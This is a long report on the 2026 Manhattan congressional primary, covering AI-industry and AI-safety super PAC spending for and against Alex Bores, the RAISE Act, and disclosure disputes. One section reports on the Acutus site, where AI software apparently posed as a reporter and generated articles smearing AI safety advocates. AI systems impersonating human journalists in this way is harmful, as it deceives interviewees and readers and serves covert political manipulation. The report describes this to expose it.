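OpenAI says it has given nothing to the Leading the Future network, though many reports call it an OpenAI super PAC. The company's June 2026 statement, *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*, said it had made no donations to any super PAC, candidate or campaign, and described the Brockmans' support as personal. Lehane had told staff in February that OpenAI would not give to 501(c)(4) groups either, because it wanted to keep control of its political spending, according to Gold in *Why OpenAI says it isn’t spending on Super PACs*. The FEC filings support the claim about super PACs, since OpenAI is not among the donors that Campaign Legal Center lists. Outsiders cannot check the claim about nonprofits because Build American AI does not disclose its donors.

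But OpenAI contributed in other ways. Lehane and others advised on creating the network, including its affiliates and its nonprofit. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that people in AI policy circles also believe he picked Vlasto to help lead it, and that neither OpenAI nor Leading the Future denied this when asked. The Tech Oversight Project calls the network Lehane's "brainchild".

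Brockman has also linked his political donations to OpenAI's mission, which makes the separation between the company and the network harder to believe, although he describes that mission as larger than any company. On this evidence, OpenAI's president funded a large part of the network and the company's chief lobbyist helped design it, but the company itself gave no money. A politician deciding whether to anger OpenAI would probably not care much that the company itself hadn't paid.

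### The announcement of 17 November

Bores was one of many Democrats hoping to succeed Jerry Nadler, who was retiring from his seat in New York's 12th congressional district in Manhattan. On 17 November 2025, Moffatt and Vlasto announced that Bores would be the network's first target. They said his "ideological and politically motivated legislation" would "handcuff" the ability of New York and the country to lead on AI jobs and innovation. The legislation was the RAISE Act, which Hochul had not yet signed or vetoed.

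The announcement therefore put pressure on a bill as well as a candidate. Think Big soon began advertising and spent $118,350 against Bores in one early week. Shortly after the ads began, Transformer reported that Hochul was considering a weaker version of the bill. Lobbyists had been asking for changes for months and she often rewrites bills, so the timing doesn't show that the ads influenced her.

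Bores treated the attack as a compliment. In a reply that Common Dreams reported, he said the network's backers were "telling on themselves" if they feared regulation by people who understood their business. The Tech Oversight Project (2025) publicly congratulated him the same day. Vlasto told Weigel that Bores was a tool of the effective altruism movement, a charge that soon appeared in the advertising.

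### Why attack someone who was already losing?

At the time of the announcement, Bores "wasn't even close to frontrunner status", in Weigel's words, and Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that he was polling in single digits. If the network had only wanted to keep him out of Congress, it could have waited to see whether he became a serious contender.

His chances make more sense as a reason to choose him if the campaign was meant to influence other legislators. Suppose Bores had one chance in six of winning the crowded primary before anyone attacked him. He would then have lost five times out of six even if the campaign changed no votes, and the network could have pointed to the result. A state legislator in Illinois or Ohio considering sponsoring an AI bill would have seen a sponsor attacked and beaten, with no easy way to tell whether the attack had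 caused the defeat.

Targeting a few legislators is also a cheap way to influence many. A fund could not afford a multimillion-dollar campaign against every legislator who sponsors an AI bill, but it can run a few and leave the rest wondering whether they will be next. The threat has to be public to work, which would explain why the network named its target seven months before the primary. Unspent money adds to the threat because anyone can look up a super PAC's cash in its filings. Fairshake had similarly used Katie Porter's defeat as a warning to other politicians.

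The network's heads say they judge candidates by their commitment to a national framework, and have not described their plan in these terms. Vlasto came closest to a threat when he told the Washington Post that Bores "just happened to be first, but he's not the last". The Post wrote that defeating candidates like Bores could signal to politicians nationwide that opposing the industry endangers their careers. Brad Carson, a former congressman who helped found the rival network Public First, said he wanted to reassure candidates that no "Death Star" would destroy them for raising AI policy. His remark, in NOTUS's *The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms*, suggests that some politicians already feared this, though saying so could also help Carson raise money.

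A simpler explanation is that Bores might have been an unusually effective opponent in Congress, because he had written the RAISE Act, knew the technology and wanted to write more AI laws there. Bores gave a similar explanation himself, telling NOTUS that $100 million was like a venture capital investment for people whose returns could be trillions. CNBC likewise attributes the campaign largely to his push for the stricter version of the bill.

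The two motives are compatible, but the other candidates' positions suggest that deterrence mattered more. Micah Lasher, who won the primary, had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on building data centres. The network could defeat Bores, the bill's best-known sponsor, without finding a candidate friendlier to the industry, and Lasher is no friendlier, at least on paper.

The plan's obvious weakness was that naming Bores made him famous. In November, Weigel already thought the attack had given Bores's campaign a "nice boost". Having announced its target, the network could not easily withdraw if he rose in the polls, and a victory for Bores would have shown other legislators that they could survive its opposition. Public opinion also made the strategy riskier than it had been for Fairshake. Weigel points out that only a small minority of Americans owned crypto. In a June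 2025 Pew Research Center survey, by contrast, more than half of respondents saw AI as a high risk to society. Legislators might therefore fear voters more than the industry's money.

### The complaint about hidden payments

On 5 May 2026, Campaign Legal Center filed a complaint with the FEC accusing Think Big and American Mission of hiding whom they pay.

Think Big had reported paying 96.8 percent of its spending, about $6.5 million, to Lantern Production Consultants. American Mission had paid 94.4 percent, over $4.1 million, to Summit Ridge Media Group. Both companies were registered in Delaware on 30 October 2025 and gave mail centres in Nevada as their addresses. Neither had a website, and Campaign Legal Center could find no clients for them outside the network. Yet the super PACs reported paying them for an improbable range of services. Lantern's work supposedly included polling, television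 ads, direct mail and text messages, and American Mission's payments to Summit Ridge included banking fees.

Federal law requires a political committee to report everyone it pays more than $200 in a year. A 1983 FEC opinion lets it leave out a vendor's subcontractors if the vendor is separate from the committee, bargains with it at arm's length and expects to have other customers. Campaign Legal Center argues that Lantern and Summit Ridge don't meet these conditions and only pass money to the firms that do the work. In 1996, the Senate candidate Woody Jenkins paid for phone calls through his media firm because he didn't want to be linked with the company making them, which had ties to the white supremacist David Duke. The FEC treated the concealment as a violation.

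The evidence against the AI super PACs is circumstantial. Public records don't show who owns or works for the two companies, and the complaint cites no document or witness from inside them. The law is also unsettled. Three FEC commissioners voted to dismiss a similar complaint about Donald Trump's campaign committee, arguing in 2022 that a committee must name subcontractors only when the company it pays is a mere conduit. Campaign Legal Center is challenging that dismissal in court. Still, the shared registration date and the lack of other customers seem to justify an investigation, which is all a complaint has to establish at this stage.

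Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* suggests that the real vendors may have wanted to avoid publicity. Political consultants usually work for one party, and politicians might punish a firm that helped a network supporting both. Hiding vendors also makes it harder to enforce the ban on coordination, since nobody can see which consultants a super PAC shares with a candidate.

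The network does not appear to have answered the accusation publicly. It did not respond to The Intercept, which reported in October that the payments through the Delaware companies had grown to more than $30 million. The FEC has not been able to act on the complaint because it needs four commissioners for a quorum and was down to two in October, according to CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day, the nation's campaign finance regulator can't enforce* (2026). By 2 December it had been unable to meet on possible violations for 19 months, the New York Times reported in a passage quoted in Political Wire's *Federal Campaign Watchdog Hobbled as 2028 Race Looms* (2026). The commission had therefore lost its quorum about a year before Campaign Legal Center filed the complaint. The Times expects dozens of the waiting complaints to be dismissed.

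## The effective altruism charge in the campaign against Bores

About a week before Leading the Future named Bores as its first target, Trump's AI adviser David Sacks accused effective altruist billionaires of paying to turn Americans against AI. In a post on X, he called their network the "Doomer Industrial Complex". "Doomer" is a pejorative term for someone who thinks AI could cause a catastrophe or even human extinction. Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reports that Sacks alleged a $1 billion plot and named Bankman-Fried and Dustin Moskovitz among its funders.

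Sacks relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies tech culture and has spent years mapping the organisations that warn about existential risk from AI. She documents hundreds of groups that want strict regulation or a halt to the most advanced systems, and traces much of their money to a few donors in the effective altruism movement: Moskovitz, Bankman-Fried, Jaan Tallinn of Skype and Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Moskovitz's Open Philanthropy gave by far the most. Weiss-Blatt concludes that the movement was built from the top down and has no grassroots base.

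She is right that the money is concentrated, but Sacks went further and claimed that it explains why Americans distrust AI. His evidence was a poll in which 83 percent of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39 percent in the United States. A poll can't show what caused that gap. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not the dangers the billionaires talk about. If $1 billion in spending had caused the distrust, Americans would presumably fear the dangers it publicized.

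Open Philanthropy replied that AI has enormous potential and "poses some unprecedented risks". According to Roytburg, Open Philanthropy has also funded technical safety research at companies including OpenAI and Anthropic. If taking effective altruist money discredits an organisation, it also discredits OpenAI, whose president paid for much of the campaign against Bores.

That month, Vlasto made a similar charge against a single politician, telling Weigel that Bores was a tool of the effective altruism movement. Vlasto and Sacks were on the same side of the argument about state AI laws, though Vlasto may not have got the idea from Sacks.

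### The messages in order

Think Big, the network's super PAC for Democratic races, aired its first ad against Bores in December 2025. The ad cost nearly $120,000, according to City & State's *Alex Bores vs. AI in NY-12* (2026). Most of the script was about AI policy, according to the Washington Post's account, which Slashdot excerpted. Think Big accused Bores of wanting "Albany bureaucrats regulating AI" and warned that his bill would create "a chaotic patchwork of state rules", cost New York jobs and "fail to keep people safe". It then described Bores as "backed by groups funded by convicted felon Sam Bankman-Fried" and asked whether that was who should be shaping AI safety "for our kids". The ad closed with a call for one national policy. Think Big attacked a safety law for doing too little, so it evidently assumed that viewers wanted AI to be safe.

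The second ad, which cost $326,000 and ran on television and online in late January 2026, was about Bores's old job at Palantir. Think Big claimed he had made hundreds of thousands of dollars from "building and selling the tech for ICE" (Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the federal agency that carries out deportations). Bores's campaign sent cease-and-desist letters to the super PAC and to television stations. Vlasto responded by accusing Bores of hypocrisy and of pushing AI legislation "to appease his ideologically motivated doomer supporters".

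In March, Think Big brought up Bankman-Fried again in a mailer. It claimed that Bores had once had more than $100,000 in support from the former head of FTX, according to MEXC's *Sam Bankman Fried’s past political cash gives AI PAC fuel*, a repost of a CoinDesk report. The mailer also told voters that "Bankman-Fried's buddies are bankrolling Bores for Congress".

By May, Vlasto had added Anthropic to the charge. An unofficial copy of The Verge's May article quotes him as saying that Bores had been "bought and sold" by Anthropic and the effective altruist community. Think Big used the same phrase in a television ad that ran during a candidates' debate in June, but blamed "corporate interests" (Izaguirre, 2026, *A Kennedy, Kellyanne Conway’s ex-husband and a former Palantir data scientist debated*). Later that month, in an Associated Press story carried by Fortune (2026), Vlasto blamed "Anthropic,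 its investors and the dark-money groups it funds" and left out effective altruism.

| Date | Message | Known cost | Claim | Effective altruism | AI policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Announcement by Moffatt and Vlasto | None | Bores's legislation would hold back New York and the country on AI | No | Yes |
| November 2025 | Vlasto to Weigel | None | Bores is a tool of effective altruism | Yes, by name | No |
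| December 2025 | Ad | Nearly $120,000 | The RAISE Act creates a patchwork; groups funded by Bankman-Fried back Bores | Through Bankman-Fried | Yes |
| January 2026 | Television and online ad | $326,000 | Bores profited from building technology for ICE | No | No |
| January 2026 | Vlasto to City & State | None | Bores writes AI bills to please "doomer supporters" | By implication | Yes |
| March 2026 | Mailer | Unknown | Bankman-Fried helped Bores in 2022 and his "buddies" pay for him now | Through Bankman-Fried | None reported |
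| May 2026 | Vlasto to The Verge | None | Anthropic and the effective altruist community own Bores | Yes, by name | None reported |
| June 2026 | Television ad | Unknown | Corporate interests own Bores | None reported | None reported |
| June 2026 | Vlasto to the Associated Press | None | Anthropic and dark money are trying to send Bores to Congress | No | No |

The table is incomplete because news reports quote only parts of the mailer and the June ad, and Think Big also sent out other material. In the reported wording, the phrase "effective altruism" appears only in what Vlasto told journalists, while the ads and the mailer mention Bankman-Fried instead.

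Think Big spent nearly half of its money in roughly the last three weeks of the campaign. The Verge estimated its spending at $2.4 million in May, and Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* showed $4.17 million in early June. The Associated Press reported $7.6 million on 17 June, and Fortune (2026) put the total at about $8 million after the primary. These totals don't show how much went to messages about Bankman-Fried, but the ads were still mentioning him in June. Wieder's *'I got crushed'*, a Los Angeles Times article from that month, lists him among the tech billionaires whose support the ads held against Bores.

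### Bankman-Fried's $100,000

The claim about 2022 is basically true. Bankman-Fried's super PAC spent $100,000 supporting Bores that year, when he first ran for the State Assembly, according to Wieder. TokenPost's *Think Big PAC Targets NY Congressional Candidate Alex Bores* reports that state election filings confirm the mailer's figure.

Journalists had also reported the connection well before the AI industry's campaign against Bores. In August 2022, three months before FTX collapsed, The Intercept's *FTX-Backed PACs Expand the Crypto Lobby in Congress* (2022) reported that Bankman-Fried's brother Gabe had co-hosted a fundraiser for Bores. It counted Bores's primary victory among the early successes of the political committees that FTX's managers backed.

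The $100,000 was less than half a percent of what Protect Our Future, Bankman-Fried's fund for congressional primaries, spent that year. It probably mattered more to Bores, since $100,000 is a large sum in a state legislative race.

Think Big's wording is harder to defend. The December ad described the support in the present tense, although Bankman-Fried was by then in prison and his company had been bankrupt for three years. The sentence might be literally true if a group that took his money before 2022 was backing Bores in 2025, but Think Big named no such group. The mailer's claim about Bankman-Fried's "buddies" is too vague to check, because the word could mean his former colleagues or anyone who shares a philosophy with him.

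Bankman-Fried's standing in mid-2022 also affects what it meant to accept his help. He had become the Democratic National Committee's largest single donor that May. The Intercept was sceptical of him in its August article, but in September it took $500,000 from his foundation for its coverage of pandemic prevention, and it disclosed the grant in later reporting. Executives at Andreessen Horowitz, now Leading the Future's biggest donor, held a fundraiser in April 2022 for Ritchie Torres, a Democratic congressman from New York, and Bankman-Fried co-hosted another for Torres in June. *The Industry That Shared SBF's Donor Circles Is Now Using His Name* (Grigera Naón, 2026) makes the more general point that several people now active in the AI industry's political push moved in donor circles that overlapped with Bankman-Fried's.

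Bores benefited from Bankman-Fried's money before anyone outside FTX had much reason to suspect fraud. The money is still relevant to the effective altruism charge. Bankman-Fried's spokesman said at the time that his committees supported champions of pandemic prevention, one of the movement's main causes, which suggests that people close to the movement liked Bores nearly three years before he introduced the RAISE Act.

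### How close Bores was to effective altruism

Better evidence of a tie comes from the movement's own websites. In October 2025, a month before Leading the Future named its target, a writer on LessWrong, a forum where many people worry about advanced AI, argued that donating to Bores was among the most cost-effective opportunities he had ever come across. His April 2026 follow-up, *Update on the Alex Bores campaign*, repeats the reasoning that Bores would be a strong champion of AI safety legislation in Congress, with a focus on catastrophic risks. The discussion of the update includes an estimate, much like those effective altruists use to compare charities, that a $3,500 donation would produce an increase of a little over 0.04 percent, presumably in Bores's chance of winning.

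*Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act* made a similar appeal on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. Its author added a note that the appeal was personal and not made on behalf of the effective altruism community. One commenter praised Bores for his "great EA-minded staff" and his interest in the movement's other priorities, and called him one of the few potential politicians to have shown any concern about existential risk from AI. The same commenter thought effective altruists worried far too much that a political donation would hurt their careers.

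Employees of AI companies also donated. Transformer's tracker lists 56 contributions to Bores from Anthropic employees. Wieder reports that Dream NYC, a super PAC created to support him, got most of its money from two people who work on AI safety, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI.

It is hard to deny that effective altruists and AI safety researchers were an important part of Bores's support. But Vlasto's claim that Bores was a tool implies that his donors directed him, and none of this evidence shows that. The online appeals came after the legislature had passed his bill, and the one on the EA Forum introduced him as the bill's author, so the simplest reading is that these donors supported him because of what he had already done. The help in 2022 came before the bill, so people in the movement may have influenced his thinking earlier. But he has a technical background and could have concluded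 on his own that AI might be dangerous.

Bores also handled the bill more like a legislator trying to get it passed than a politician under instructions. He and Gounardes dropped the outside audits and the employee protections before the vote, and later accepted a version without the ban on deploying dangerous models. People concerned mainly with catastrophe would have wanted to keep all three.

### Palantir and immigration enforcement

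The Palantir ad made the most serious accusation, because it concerned Bores's own conduct. Its factual basis is that he worked at Palantir while the company held a contract with ICE, as City & State had reported before the ad ran. Bores says that he never worked on that contract and that he refused to include immigration work in a Justice Department contract he did work on. He is named on a 2018 patent for a database system that, according to his campaign, was used on a Justice Department contract to read big banks' loan records.

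The ad was accurate if it meant that a company serving ICE had paid Bores a good salary. But Think Big accused him of building and selling the technology himself and of "powering their deportations", and it produced no public evidence for that. Vlasto's reply to the cease-and-desist letter suggests that Think Big had none. He demanded that Bores disclose which products he had worked on and whether Palantir had used them in its relationship with ICE, although Think Big had already made claims about both to viewers.

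Voters could also fairly ask why Bores stayed at Palantir so long. He says he left because of its work for ICE, but City & State notes that the controversy began well before he left.

In a letter, his lawyers called the claims "false and defamatory" and complained that Think Big had bought the airtime late on a Friday, too late for stations to pull the ad before the weekend ended. Think Big kept running it. The ad's subject was well chosen for the district because federal agents had recently killed two people in Minneapolis, and Micah Lasher spent that weekend there protesting against ICE.

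Leading the Future was in an awkward position because one of its own backers was Palantir's co-founder Joe Lonsdale, a Trump supporter. When City & State asked about him, Vlasto said Lonsdale had given to American Mission, the Republican affiliate, and not to Think Big. The filings are consistent with this, so his money may not have paid for any of the ad. But the same two men run both affiliates, and American Mission was promoting a Trump loyalist in Texas. Leading the Future's opposition to Bores therefore can't have come from a principled objection to helping Trump's government deport people.

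### "Bought and sold"

By June, Bores had a lot of AI money supporting him. According to Fortune's figures, groups backing him, including one that Anthropic funded, had outspent Think Big by more than two to one by the end of the race. Vlasto could reasonably point out that a candidate who ran against the influence of big AI companies had help from one of them.

His opponents in the primary said much the same. Lasher said at the June debate that Bores was telling only "half the story" by mentioning the AI company trying to defeat him but not Anthropic and a crypto billionaire who had spent $3.5 million to help him. Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, said Bores's plans for regulating AI were "a dream come true" for the industry and would give it too much power. Bores answered that "Trump disinformation is coming from inside the party", according to Izaguirre. This was unfair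 to Lasher, who was right about the money.

But "bought" implies that Bores gave something in return, which is doubtful because he introduced the RAISE Act in March 2025, before any of these super PACs existed. The bill covered Anthropic as well as its competitors. The accusation is also hard to reconcile with Think Big's first ad, which claimed the bill would "crush innovation", because an AI company would seem to have little reason to buy the author of such a bill.

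The two claims could both be true if Anthropic wanted rules that would hurt its rivals more than itself. A company that already writes detailed safety plans loses little when the law requires them, while a competitor without such plans has to catch up. Economists have found many cases of established firms welcoming regulation for this reason. Anthropic's advantage would have been small, however, because the paperwork was a minor expense for any company large enough to be covered. The original ban on deployment could have hurt a careless competitor much more than the paperwork, but it would also have threatened Anthropic's own releases.

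Vlasto also said in June that his side had been predicting Anthropic's spending "from day one". The December ad named Bankman-Fried and did not mention Anthropic. By the summer, Anthropic was probably the better target because its spending was current and its connection to AI needed no explanation.

### What the charge did for Leading the Future

A direct attack on the RAISE Act would have been difficult. The New York Senate had passed it almost unanimously, most Americans saw AI as a serious risk, and requiring companies to publish a safety plan is easy to defend to voters. According to Grigera Naón, Leading the Future's heads have said they would run whatever campaign proved most effective. The reported messages to voters after the first ad contained little or nothing about the bill.

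Talking about Bores's supporters avoided the problem. A viewer who hears that a convicted felon's groups are behind a candidate learns nothing about incident reports or stolen model weights, and may not feel any need to. Bankman-Fried was especially useful for this because most people already knew he had gone to prison. Think Big did not have to explain his crime, which was taking his customers' money and had nothing to do with AI.

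The word "doomer" suggested that only people who expect the end of the world could want such a law. Some of Bores's donors do think human extinction is a real possibility. But the bill would also make sense to someone who thought extinction very unlikely and wanted to know when a powerful model had been stolen. Vlasto's statement in January treated all the law's supporters as if they shared the fears of the most worried ones. Those supporters included nearly the whole state Senate, and few senators can have read much about existential risk.

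The charge is weak as an argument about policy. Adelstein told Roytburg that the agreement of some wealthy people "isn't an argument against it". But voters do have a reason to care who supports a candidate, since most of them can't judge a dispute over frontier models and a primary has no party labels to guide them. It is useful for a voter to know that one philosophical movement has paid for much of the research and advocacy on a subject. It is also useful for a legislator who keeps hearing the same view from what look like a dozen independent groups. An ad that explained this would have been fair, but Think Big's messages mostly skipped the explanation and brought up Bankman-Fried.

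Bores's side used guilt by association as well. One of the commercials supporting him during the June debate featured a robotic voice introducing itself as the AI super PAC funded by "Trump's megadonors", and Bores repeated the phrase when the debate resumed. The phrase was accurate, since the Brockmans were major donors to Trump's super PAC, and in Manhattan a link to Trump was probably more damaging than one to effective altruism. Voters didn't learn much from it about the case for a single national AI law either.

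### Manhattan voters or political professionals

The network seems to have used different language for different audiences. In November 2025, people who work in AI policy had opinions about effective altruism, as did many investors, congressional staff and technology reporters, and Vlasto used the term with journalists they read. Few people on the Upper East Side probably had an opinion about it, and the ads and the mailer referred to things a Manhattan Democrat would already recognise and dislike: a famous fraudster, deportations and corporate money.

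The early timing also suggests that voters weren't the only audience. Think Big's $120,000 ad campaign was tiny for the New York television market and aired six months before the primary, when hardly anyone was paying attention. But it got Leading the Future coverage in the Washington Post and on CNN, and other politicians could see that sponsoring an AI bill might lead someone to search their past donors. The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount* reports that some people saw the whole race as an attempt to make "an early and brutal example" of an opponent.

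Late in the race, though, the network was plainly trying to change votes. It spent nearly $4 million on a Manhattan primary in three weeks, which is too much to spend just to impress a few hundred congressional aides.

Donors may have been another audience for the charge. If candidates learn that attack ads will cite money from effective altruists years later, some will decline it, and some donors will hold back to avoid harming candidates. The disclaimer on the EA Forum appeal suggests that at least one supporter was already being careful. This effect would be hard to measure because there is no record of donations that people decided not to make.

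### The Acutus news site

Bores was one target of a wider effort against AI safety advocates, some of it anonymous. In the spring of 2026, Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI advocacy group Encode, received an email from a reporter called Michael Chen. Chen asked for comment on a Tennessee AI bill for a publication called The Wire by Acutus, and offered only a written interview. Calvin forwarded the message to Tyler Johnston, who runs the AI safety nonprofit the Midas Project, according to Tom's Hardware's *News site linked to OpenAI super PAC sent bots posing as journalists*.

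In *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, published by Model Republic, Johnston found no trace of a Michael Chen at Acutus. Acutus had launched on 29 December 2025 and had since published 94 articles without bylines or named editors. Johnston ran all of them through Pangram, an AI-text detector, which classified 69 percent as entirely AI-generated, another 28 percent as partly AI-generated, and only three articles as human-written.

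The site's public code supports the result, which matters because detectors make mistakes. The code contains a button labelled "Generate Story Draft", a box for background information "for the AI to use", and a field for questions that an "AI interviewer" should ask. Johnston concludes that Chen was most likely software. The site also exposed editing records showing that an automated reviewer had marked 42 of the 94 articles as needing revision. The operators published them anyway, typically ten seconds after dealing with the last correction. Joseph Fuller, a Harvard Business School professor, had given his thoughts on hiring to Acutus, which he described on LinkedIn as the work of independent journalists.

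About 15 percent of the articles were about AI. They criticised Anthropic and states that regulate AI, and blamed journalists and campaigners for recent violence against OpenAI. One concerned John Sherman, a broadcaster who had said on his podcast that people would burn down data centres if they understood the risks of AI. Acutus named the clients of Sherman's unrelated video business and reported that it had asked them whether they would keep working with him. Acutus also targeted PauseAI, which wants to halt development of more powerful systems. PauseAI's *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates* pointed out in response that Anthropic and the computer scientist Stuart Russell had given similar warnings. None of the articles Johnston describes was about Bores.

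Johnston linked the site to Leading the Future in several steps. He found only four posts on X that linked to Acutus, and Patrick Hynes, president of the Republican public relations firm Novus Public Affairs, had written or shared two of them. Acutus had quoted Hynes in an article, and its coverage matched the interests of several Novus clients, including Targeted Victory, the consulting firm that Moffatt co-founded. This is suggestive, but each step is an inference, and Futurism's *Pressing Matter* called the connection "not a smoking gun". A public relations firm may also run a website for many clients at once. Johnston thought more than a third of the articles read like paid advocacy, much of it for pharmaceutical, crypto and property interests.

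Leading the Future's reply confirmed that somebody working for the network had used Acutus, which Johnston had not been able to prove. According to Obsolete, a newsletter critical of the AI industry, the network wrote that it had not known about the platform, that "a third-party vendor used it without our knowledge", and that it had ended the vendor's contract. The reply does not establish that Leading the Future created the site, paid for it directly or chose its targets. Leading the Future did not name the vendor, and outsiders would struggle to find the name in the super PACs' filings, which report nearly all of their spending as payments to two Delaware companies.

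### The "Jonathan Doomer" account

Johnston later worked with the journalist Taylor Lorenz on a second investigation, which connected Build American AI, the network's nonprofit, to two X accounts that seemed to be on opposite sides. One was called "Doomers are dumb", and the other, @JonathanDoomer, posed as an extreme opponent of AI. The second account answered a warning about AI with a picture of an assault rifle and the words "we don’t call 911". Two weeks later, property belonging to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was attacked. Other posts predicted an AI apocalypse within a year and boasted of mailing dryer lint to technology companies to sabotage the ventilation of their data centres.

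Obsolete reports that people associated with the super PAC had blamed this kind of language for the attacks on Altman. If Lorenz and Johnston are right, someone connected to the network was fabricating examples of the extremism that the network's allies attributed to AI safety advocates. There is no evidence that the account influenced whoever attacked Altman's property.

It is less clear how directly Leading the Future was responsible. The Tech Oversight Project titled its June summary *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges*, but the text describes the accounts only as "tied to people connected to" the super PAC. That could mean anything from an instruction by the network's heads to a contractor acting alone. The group also says that Leading the Future's affiliates were almost the only ones spreading the accounts' content, which included memes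 that used pictures of people with Down syndrome to mock the industry's critics. It names Vlasto and the OpenAI executive Jason Kwon among those who shared the content, though sharing a post doesn't prove that a person knew who was behind the account. Johnston also has a stake, since he heads an AI safety group and says that the same political machine had targeted him through an anonymous account.

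OpenAI told Wired in May that it had given Leading the Future and Build American AI no "funding or any other support". It did not answer the questions Obsolete sent in September. Leading the Future's statement about the vendor addressed only Acutus.

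## The money raised to defend Bores

In late 2025, two former members of Congress, the Oklahoma Democrat Brad Carson and the Utah Republican Chris Stewart, responded to Leading the Future's launch by founding Public First to raise money in support of stricter AI rules. By the time New York voted in June 2026, the groups defending Bores had spent more than twice as much as the super PAC attacking him.

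### Public First

Public First has much the same structure as its rival. Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) nonprofit, sits above three super PACs. Jobs and Democracy PAC, which Carson leads, supports Democrats, and Stewart's Defending Our Values supports Republicans. The third, also called Public First, mostly collects money for the other two.

When Anthropic (2026) announced its first gift to the nonprofit, it listed the policies both organisations support. They want the companies building the most powerful models to show the public how they manage risks. They also support export controls on AI chips and rules aimed at AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks. Like Leading the Future, they favour a federal framework, but they oppose preemption of state laws unless Congress passes stronger safeguards.

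Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, that Leading the Future wants legislators to expect an attack if they push for AI rules without the industry's input, while Public First wants them to expect help. A strong defence of Bores could therefore help Public First even if he lost, though Kovacevich thinks the group badly wanted to say it had elected a champion of regulation.

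Carson said in February 2026 that his group had raised nearly $50 million. By 30 June it had raised more than $80 million, a quarter of it in the previous ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). The group announced these figures itself, as Leading the Future did with its totals.

### Anthropic's $40 million

Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million on 12 February 2026 and announced another $20 million on 21 July, four weeks after the primary. News outlets widely assumed that the first gift would pay for election advertising. A week after that gift, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026) reported that Public First's Democratic arm was spending $450,000 to support Bores, while Leading the Future's side had already spent $1.1 million attacking him.

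In April, Anthropic disclosed that it had barred Public First Action from using the money to influence federal elections. According to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*, it disclosed this only after a reporter asked whether the gift complied with the ban on political contributions by government contractors. Neither Anthropic nor Public First had corrected the earlier reports, and Transformer suggested that the confusion had helped Public First by making it look like a match for Leading the Future. In July, Anthropic (2026) openly stated a broader condition, that neither gift may influence the election of any candidate for federal, state or local office.

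The restriction still allows a lot. Public First Action ran an ad saying that New Jersey needed leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer and asking voters to call him about AI safeguards. Such an ad may count as public education for tax purposes because it doesn't tell anyone how to vote.

Anthropic's gift may also have made it easier for the nonprofit to spend other donors' money on elections. Lawyers usually take the tax rule on 501(c)(4)s to mean that less than half of their spending can go to elections. If Public First Action spent $20 million from Anthropic on education, it could spend almost $20 million from other donors on elections without breaking that rule. Outsiders can't check how it divided the money.

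### Who paid for the ads

Public First's super PACs spent heavily in Manhattan, though in April they had disclosed only $3.48 million of election spending and Transformer had asked whether the network was a "paper tiger". Jobs and Democracy PAC (2026) reported spending $3.9 million on the race by 9 June. Its eventual total in support of Bores was $13.2 million, according to Citation Needed's *Public First* tracker, which draws on FEC data. It must therefore have spent more than $9 million in the last two weeks.

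Between April and June, Jobs and Democracy PAC received nearly $10 million from the nonprofit and $3.3 million from the Public First super PAC, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). The nonprofit keeps its donors secret, so the original source of about three quarters of this money from affiliates is not public.

The $3.3 million is easier to trace, and it came mainly from people at Anthropic. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, gave the Public First super PAC $1 million on 4 May. Five Anthropic employees gave about $2.15 million in June, nearly all of it between the 8th and the 11th. The largest of these gifts was $999,900 from Peter Lofgren, a member of the technical staff. An employee of Google DeepMind gave $250,000. These donations account for almost everything the super PAC raised that quarter. It passed nearly all of the money to Jobs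 and Democracy PAC, so Amodei almost certainly helped pay for Bores's ads, even if Anthropic did not.

Voters learned little of this before the primary. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* and Axios both reported the donations from filings that were not released until July.

The groups attacking Bores were more open about their donors than the groups defending him. Think Big got its funds largely from Leading the Future, whose main donors had been named in filings months earlier. Leading the Future hid its vendors and has a secretive nonprofit of its own, but a Manhattan voter could still find out that Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz were paying to defeat Bores, though not who had given most of the money to elect him. Public First's spokesperson didn't answer when Transformer asked in April how much of the group's money could go to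 elections. Some donors may have had an innocent reason to stay anonymous, such as fear of losing a chance at a government job, but their anonymity still made it harder for voters to learn what they hoped to get.

### Larsen, the Guardrails Alliance and individual donors

Chris Larsen, the co-founder and executive chairman of the crypto company Ripple, funded a separate super PAC, You Can Push Back. He gave it $3 million on 10 April and $500,000 on 21 April, according to Follow the Crypto's *Chris Larsen*. You Can Push Back's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) shows that all but $1,500 of the money it raised through May came from him. By then it had spent $1.9 million on independent expenditures and another $1 million on operating costs, mainly consultants, including $350,000 for a field programme. In June, You Can Push Back (2026) reported a television purchase of about $779,000.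 Larsen funded the group even though Ripple had been one of the biggest donors to Fairshake, the model for Leading the Future.

The Guardrails Alliance registered in May with support from the American Federation of Teachers, the American Association of University Professors, the Working Families Party and other progressive groups, along with current and former tech workers. It bought its first ads, for $250,000, on 18 June, five days before the vote. Wimbish (2026), in *Tech Industry Defector in NY-12 Gets Boost From New Super PAC*, reported that the group had already raised $5 million. At the end of June it had less than $400,000 in cash, so the $5 million may have included pledges or money for its sister nonprofit.

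Two AI safety workers largely funded the super PAC Dream NYC, which had spent about $580,000 by early June. Daniel Ziegler, a machine learning researcher at Anthropic, gave it at least $550,000, according to Transformer.

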